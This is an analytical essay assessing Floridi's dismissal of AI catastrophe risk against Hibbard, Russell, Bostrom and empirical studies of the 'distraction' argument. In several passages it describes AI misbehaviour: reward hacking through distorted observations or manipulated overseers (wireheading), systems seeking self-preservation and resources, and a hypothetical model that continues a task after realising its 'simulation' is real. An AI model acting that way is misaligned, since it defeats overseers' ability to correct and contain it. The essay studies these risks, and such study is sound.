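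A more charitable reading is that Turing's question is too vague to settle in general but has clear answers in some cases, just as "bald" is vague but a man with a full head of hair is clearly not bald. Floridi could then say that toasters and dishwashers clearly do not think, and that the machines of 2015 were like them. This makes his position consistent, but the comparison with a toaster becomes a judgment about particular machines, which he would have to make again as they change. In the sentence after he dismissed the question, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He wanted to replace the question with a test of what machines can do, whereas Floridi accepts the dismissal but still returns to the question.

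### Danger without understanding

A few sentences after the dishwasher example, Floridi concludes that "any apocalyptic vision of AI is just silly", since machines outperform people without thinking. Searle had drawn a similar conclusion in his review. He argued that if people fear a malicious superintelligence will destroy them, the malice has to be real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness.

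Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Searle on 20 September 2014, before the issue's cover date. His *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* argues against Searle that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Computers that drive cars can already hurt people, which is why Google worked so hard on the safety of its cars, and computers that ran the whole world economy could do far more harm.

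Hibbard also lists ways this could go wrong without malice. One is "wireheading", in which a system secures its reward without doing what its designers wanted to reward. It might distort its own observations, or alter the people whose approval it is rewarded for so that they approve of whatever it does. He adds that people competing with one another through such machines will be careless about these dangers.

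Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explained the mechanism in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI and has a stake in the argument, but Russell's point doesn't depend on MIRI's support. He was worried about machines that make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that score well on the objective people have given them. If the objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often set the others to extreme values.

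Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a factory and a village, and its objective is to maximise the factory's output. Let x be the factory's share and y the village's, and suppose that output F rises with every extra unit of water:

maximise F(x), where x + y = 100 and neither share is negative

The best solution is x = 100 and y = 0. The village gets nothing because y doesn't appear in the objective. The program doesn't need to hate the villagers or know what a village is. Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since both help it complete almost any task.

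MIRI also gives a real example of harm on a smaller scale. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software set off millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Nobody thinks the software understood money. The example shows that the size of the damage depends on what a system controls and how fast it works. But the loss fell on one company, so it doesn't prove that mindless systems could threaten humanity.

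Floridi's inference therefore fails as it stands. The absence of understanding rules out the scenario, common in films, in which a machine resents its makers and rebels. To rule out every apocalyptic vision, he would also have to show that systems without understanding can never become capable enough, across enough different tasks, to do damage on that scale. Enveloping might limit them in this way, but that is a prediction about ability, and the difference between a person and a dishwasher doesn't support it. If anything, Floridi's position is weaker than Searle's here. Searle denied that the computer Deep Blue had literally played chess, while Floridi insists that machines succeed without understanding, which is the premise Hibbard and Russell need for their argument.

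The fear of a very capable system with no mind also fits neither of Floridi's two Churches, which he introduces as believers and disbelievers in true AI. People with this fear are not believers, because they think a machine needs no mind to be dangerous, and they are not AItheists, because they think there is plenty to worry about. They might still qualify as singularitarians under the three dogmas, but only if they also think superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future.

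Bostrom himself is a poor fit. MIRI points out that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning it leaves open whether the machine has conscious experience. He was also less sure about the timing than the experts he cited. The median answer in a 2013 survey gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2070, but Bostrom thought a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive by 2075 or 2100 was too low.

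### Agency without intelligence

Floridi later called his account of mindless success "agency without intelligence". *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023), an editorial published in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, says that language models do not think, reason or understand, and are "not a step towards any sci-fi AI". Floridi was impressed by ChatGPT's summary of the *Divine Comedy*, which he thought better than a mediocre student's. But when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, the program failed to answer "Laura". "Forget passing the Turing Test", he wrote. Two years later, GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in San Diego.

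The word "agency" is new. For Floridi, an agent interacts with its surroundings, learns from the results and can change its own rules accordingly. A river that carves a valley is an agent only in a trivial sense, because it learns nothing from doing so. Until recently, anything that could learn to act more successfully was an animal or a person, and so had some intelligence. Floridi holds that AI can learn in this way without intelligence. M. van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, disputes that language models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents.

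*La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference"), which Mondadori published in November 2025, develops the idea at book length. In the preface to the Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi (2026) predicts that people will come to use "AI" as they use "horsepower", without taking the word literally. He considers agency without intelligence as revolutionary as a new form of intelligence would be. In the book, he also conjectures that generative AI is inherently fallible and blames talk of apocalyptic risk on a mixture of investment hype and science fiction.

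In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview for a foundation of Italian scholars in North America, Floridi said that AI systems now translate, diagnose and do advanced mathematics "without understanding anything whatsoever". He replaced his earlier example of a toaster with his grandmother's coffee pot, which he said understands as much as the phone that beats him at chess. He also drew a moral conclusion that is not in the 2015 essay. He argued that because a system without understanding cannot answer for what it does, responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it, even when it is hard to say which of them is responsible.

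This position is clearer than the essay's. "Agency" explains how machines can be, as the essay put it, "smart agents" and yet no cleverer than a toaster. The argument about responsibility is a sensible answer to anyone who wants to blame the software. But neither answers Hibbard, because holding Knight Capital's managers responsible would not have stopped the trades, and a fallible system can be dangerous because it makes mistakes.

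The new vocabulary brings Floridi closer to the people he dismisses. A system that pursues goals successfully, learns from experience and rewrites its own rules without understanding what it is doing is much like what Russell described. Floridi accepts smaller versions of the danger. The book's opening chapter discusses autonomous weapons and notes that AI in Ukraine and Gaza has cut the time for human decisions to seconds. But he leaves hypothetical scenarios to futurologists, whom he calls "our new astrologers", and the only limit the preface puts on artificial agency is human intelligence. If that means the designers' intelligence, the limit is weak, since chess programs have long played better than the people who wrote them.

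In the interview, Floridi says that enthusiasts and catastrophists both see AI as "an intelligence on its way to surpassing us". That is true of some of them, but Hibbard argued in 2014 that the danger doesn't depend on whether the machine has any of the attributes of human thought, and Floridi still hasn't replied to that argument.

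## Human misuse as the risk that deserves attention

Floridi spends only a few sentences near the end of the essay on the risk he considers serious, which is that people will misuse digital technology "to the detriment of a large percentage of humanity and the whole planet". He argues that people are the problem and will remain so for the foreseeable future, and that it is better to worry about "real human stupidity" than imaginary artificial intelligence. The title makes this point with a pun on HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, using H.A.L. to stand for "Humanity At Large".

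Blaming HAL ("Humanity At Large") is vague because it means blaming everyone. Misuse usually has culprits and victims, and they are often different people. If technology harms "a large percentage" of humanity, some of the rest may be profiting. Stupidity is also narrower than misuse, which includes deliberate crime. Floridi (2022) reworks the essay in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* and corrects this by blaming "human stupidity or evil nature". He also extends the risk to "misuse, overuse, or underuse", so that failing to use a helpful technology counts as a harm too.

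### What Floridi wants people to worry about

The essay contains two lists of things that matter more than superintelligence. One covers general evils, most of them much older than the computer: environmental disasters, financial crises, religious intolerance, violent terrorism, famine, poverty, ignorance and appalling living standards.

The other list describes changes that digital technology has made. Privacy, the right to be forgotten and online identities affect how people see themselves, and social media have altered friendship. Online life crosses borders, which complicates laws tied to a territory. Conflict, crime, security and political power have also changed. Floridi adds that globalisation, many political movements and hacktivism (hacking for political ends) would have been impossible without information technology.

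Neither is a list of misuses, since famine is not a misuse of computers and a new political movement may be a good thing. Floridi calls misuse the serious risk but gives hardly any examples of it. He also conflates two claims, that the world has worse problems than AI and that the worst thing about AI is how people use it. Either could be true without the other. For example, the world could have worse problems than AI even if nobody ever misused AI.

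### From a joke to a distraction

Floridi admits that he changed his mind about singularitarians. He used to find them funny, like people in tin foil hats, but became concerned when Gates, Hawking and Musk joined them. He also came to regard their worry as "irresponsibly distracting", a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget the evils that oppress everyone else.

Floridi changed his view of the harm the belief does, but not his view of whether it is true. Another philosopher might have re-examined the arguments after so many intelligent people came to accept them. In the 2022 version, he recalls his shock when a colleague in his department argued that flying had once seemed impossible too. He replied that the same reasoning would support believing that we could become immortal. He calls it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while 2.2 billion people lack safely managed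 drinking water, and names climate change as humanity's biggest existential threat.

The charge that singularitarians have rich-world worries has support from people who write about the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats a complaint by one of its authors that wealthy parties who talk of existential risk minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". But the article also warns against dismissing existential risks entirely, and finds that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't describe the South's situation well either. Floridi's second list is open to the same charge, since people without clean water have more urgent worries than the right to be forgotten. A danger can also be real whoever worries about it, and a superintelligence that dominated humanity would affect poor countries too.

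### Testing the distraction argument

Floridi never sets the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited, so whatever goes to superintelligence is lost to other problems.
2. The other problems are real and severe.
3. Superintelligence is utterly implausible.
4. It is irresponsible to take resources from real and severe problems for the sake of an implausible one.
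5. So it is irresponsible to worry about superintelligence.

Nobody disputes that famine and poverty are severe. It is much harder now than in 2015 to maintain that superintelligence is implausible. The moral step in Floridi's argument needs a limit on how much attention is too much, because almost everything people do, including philosophy, takes a little attention away from famine. The remaining claim, that attention to one problem is lost to the others, is empirical.

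Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the claim that such narratives do distract people. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about AI's immediate harms and one about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing uniform. Across the three studies, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

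The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people continued to think more likely than catastrophe. In May, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which might suggest the headlines distracted them, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger June study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

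This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not displace people's everyday worries about AI. But the result concerns only AI's immediate harms, and Floridi was talking mainly about famine, poverty and the environment. The experiments also cannot show what happens to funding or policy. A person can worry about two risks at once, but grant money or parliamentary time spent on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating such systems as human, expresses the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

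Another survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children mobilised people most. Campaigners who talk about extinction may therefore be wasting their effort, but they are probably not reducing public concern about other risks.

Governments, however, did discuss existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of AI doomsday talk, notes that the subject came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use what governments did next as part of their evidence for assessing the distraction argument. Critics since ChatGPT have argued that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets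 technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from addressing present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that concern about extinction distracts from AI's current harms. Investment in generative AI rose steeply, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

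Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper isn't from a neutral party. Its examples show that politicians continued to act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Measuring that would take a study of budgets and legislative time.

### How Floridi and Bostrom rank problems

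Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, reads Floridi and Bostrom as a literary critic would and compares how they divide limited attention. In Simeone's account, Floridi attends to what is plausible and Bostrom to what is possible, however improbable. Floridi wants to use technology to do good, while Bostrom's priority is to avoid doing harm. Simeone sees a risk that people intent on doing good may neglect precautions, and that people intent on avoiding disaster may end up making rather impersonal calculations.

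The most useful part of the comparison borrows the idea of "slow violence" from the environmental writer Rob Nixon, who uses it to describe damage that builds up gradually and out of sight, often among the poor. Simeone applies the idea to biased software, whose victims are seldom named or counted. A superintelligence that overthrows humanity in an hour or two makes a far more dramatic story. This contrast improves on Floridi's distraction argument because it explains how the distraction is supposed to work. However, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments who read about AI catastrophe still thought the less dramatic harms were more likely.

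Simeone is less fair in writing that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom. The paper itself quotes Bostrom defending the use of probabilities, which would be pointless if logical possibility were enough.

Bostrom also answers the distraction argument directly. He recommends working on "elastic" problems, which a little extra effort would solve much faster or more fully. World peace would be wonderful, but so many people already work for it that a few more would make little difference. By this rule, the severity of famine does not settle where the next researcher should go. Floridi could reply that work on superintelligence achieves nothing if nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like. That is a reasonable worry, but it is about whether the work is useful, which doesn't depend on how much suffering there is elsewhere.

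### "Humans, and not smart machines"

In his Financial Times article, Floridi states the claim without the pun: "humans, and not smart machines, are the problem". Deliberate crime fits this claim well. An example would be criminals using AI to break into the computers of a hospital that has neglected its security.

The people who carried out the attack and the people who made it easy both showed human failings of the kind Floridi had in mind. AI still makes a difference if it lets the same criminals do more damage for less money. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where AI could make expert knowledge available to many more people who might misuse it.

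Accidents can fit the category of human misuse less well. Suppose a company tests an AI model in what it believes is a closed simulation, but a human mistake in the setup lets the model reach real computers. Suppose also that the model comes across clear signs that these computers are real and continues its task anyway, which its developers never intended.

Nobody in this case is trying to misuse anything. The model can damage real computers only because of the faulty set-up. But if it stopped when it saw signs that the computers were real, the faulty set-up would do much less harm, or none.

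Floridi would probably reply, as he did in the ISSNAF interview, that responsibility stays with people. He is right, and the company would have to answer for what its model did. But someone can be responsible for a harm without being its only cause. If a dog gets out through a gate that its owner left open and bites the postman, the owner is responsible, but a different dog might not have bitten anyone. An owner who wants to prevent more bites should train the dog as well as keep the gate shut. Similarly, a company can check its test settings more carefully and train its models to stop when something looks wrong.

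He could go further and say that people also made the model reckless, so the cause was human. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this as the "argument from human frailty", according to which AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as ignorance, carelessness or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

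They agree that dealing with familiar human failings would prevent many serious harms. But people can both do that and study superintelligence, and may have to study it to learn which failings matter most. Some failings may be impossible to correct in time. The leading experts disagree so widely about the danger of AI that at least some of them must be badly wrong.

Their other objection is the most damaging to Floridi. If every harm counts as human because people built the machine, then "humans are the problem" is true of any technology, including HAL in the film and a superintelligence that enslaved everyone. Unless some dangers can be attributed partly to how a machine behaves, the slogan gives no reason to worry about one thing more than another.

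### The Aeon version and Floridi's position in 2026

In May 2016 Floridi reworked the essay for the online magazine Aeon as *Should we be afraid of AI?* He kept the two Churches and the film characters but dropped H.A.L. from the title. The new opening compares the future of AI to a dark room, where people can panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He also quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Turing. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Hawking's warning rests on this "intelligence explosion" argument, which Floridi had left out in 2015.

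Floridi answers Good with an example rather than an argument: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and removed 16 hours later because it had absorbed its users' abuse and was praising Hitler. Tay doesn't refute Good, since one bad chatbot is little evidence of what later machines could do. But it is the example of misuse that the original essay lacked. Malicious users exploited software that repeated whatever it received, and Microsoft had failed to foresee them.

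In the passages in Futurist Gerd's *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi*, Floridi also softened his language. He called Singularitarianism "implausible" instead of "ludicrously implausible", and described superintelligence as something not to lose sleep over instead of a "laughable" concern.

The most practical addition comes at the end, where Floridi (2016) makes five recommendations:

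- AI should be environment-friendly, by which he means that people should use it against the world's concrete evils.
- It should treat people as ends and never as mere means, a principle he takes from Kant.
- Everyone should share the benefits of the changes it brings to work, and society should bear the costs.
- Its power to predict behaviour should not undermine freedom or dignity, whether in marketing or in fighting crime.
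- It should make people more human.

In 2015, famine, poverty and other such problems were reasons to stop talking about AI. Here they are reasons to build "the smartest technologies we can". This is more constructive, but it makes much depend on how those technologies behave. The recommendations, like the pun, are addressed to "we" and don't name anyone who should act on them. Sharing the benefits of automation is a job for governments, and advertisers would lose money if they respected people's autonomy.

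Floridi is more specific in the 2026 ISSNAF interview, where he agrees that the risks worth attention are things like biased algorithms, gaps in responsibility and AI's environmental impact. He says he made the case against both enthusiasts and catastrophists in an Italian magazine in February 2020 and has not changed his mind. He has become less alarmed about jobs, though. In 2015 he listed job losses among the real and worrying issues, but now he says warnings of a "jobs apocalypse" have an abysmal record and that AI changes the kind of work more than the amount. He points out that Amazon first attributed its cuts of about 30,000 office jobs mainly to AI, then said AI was not the reason for the vast majority of them.

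Floridi still holds that predictions of catastrophe draw attention away from risks that are "concrete and dull", but his own example counts against this. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose guidelines influenced the EU's AI Act, and recalls that the group spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance. It met several years after Hawking's and Musk's warnings, which evidently had not kept it from discussing these subjects.

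Floridi's tone has hardened again in recent weeks. In an interview that Fernandes Garcia posted on 3 December, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he calls the theory of an AI apocalypse a sum of disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. In November he had told an Italian news agency that there is also a "good fear" of AI, because it is an extremely powerful tool. Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026) lists his real fears as who controls what, data and the environmental impact. "Who controls what" is a better question than the one H.A.L. suggests, because answering it means naming particular companies and governments, which somebody can then regulate.
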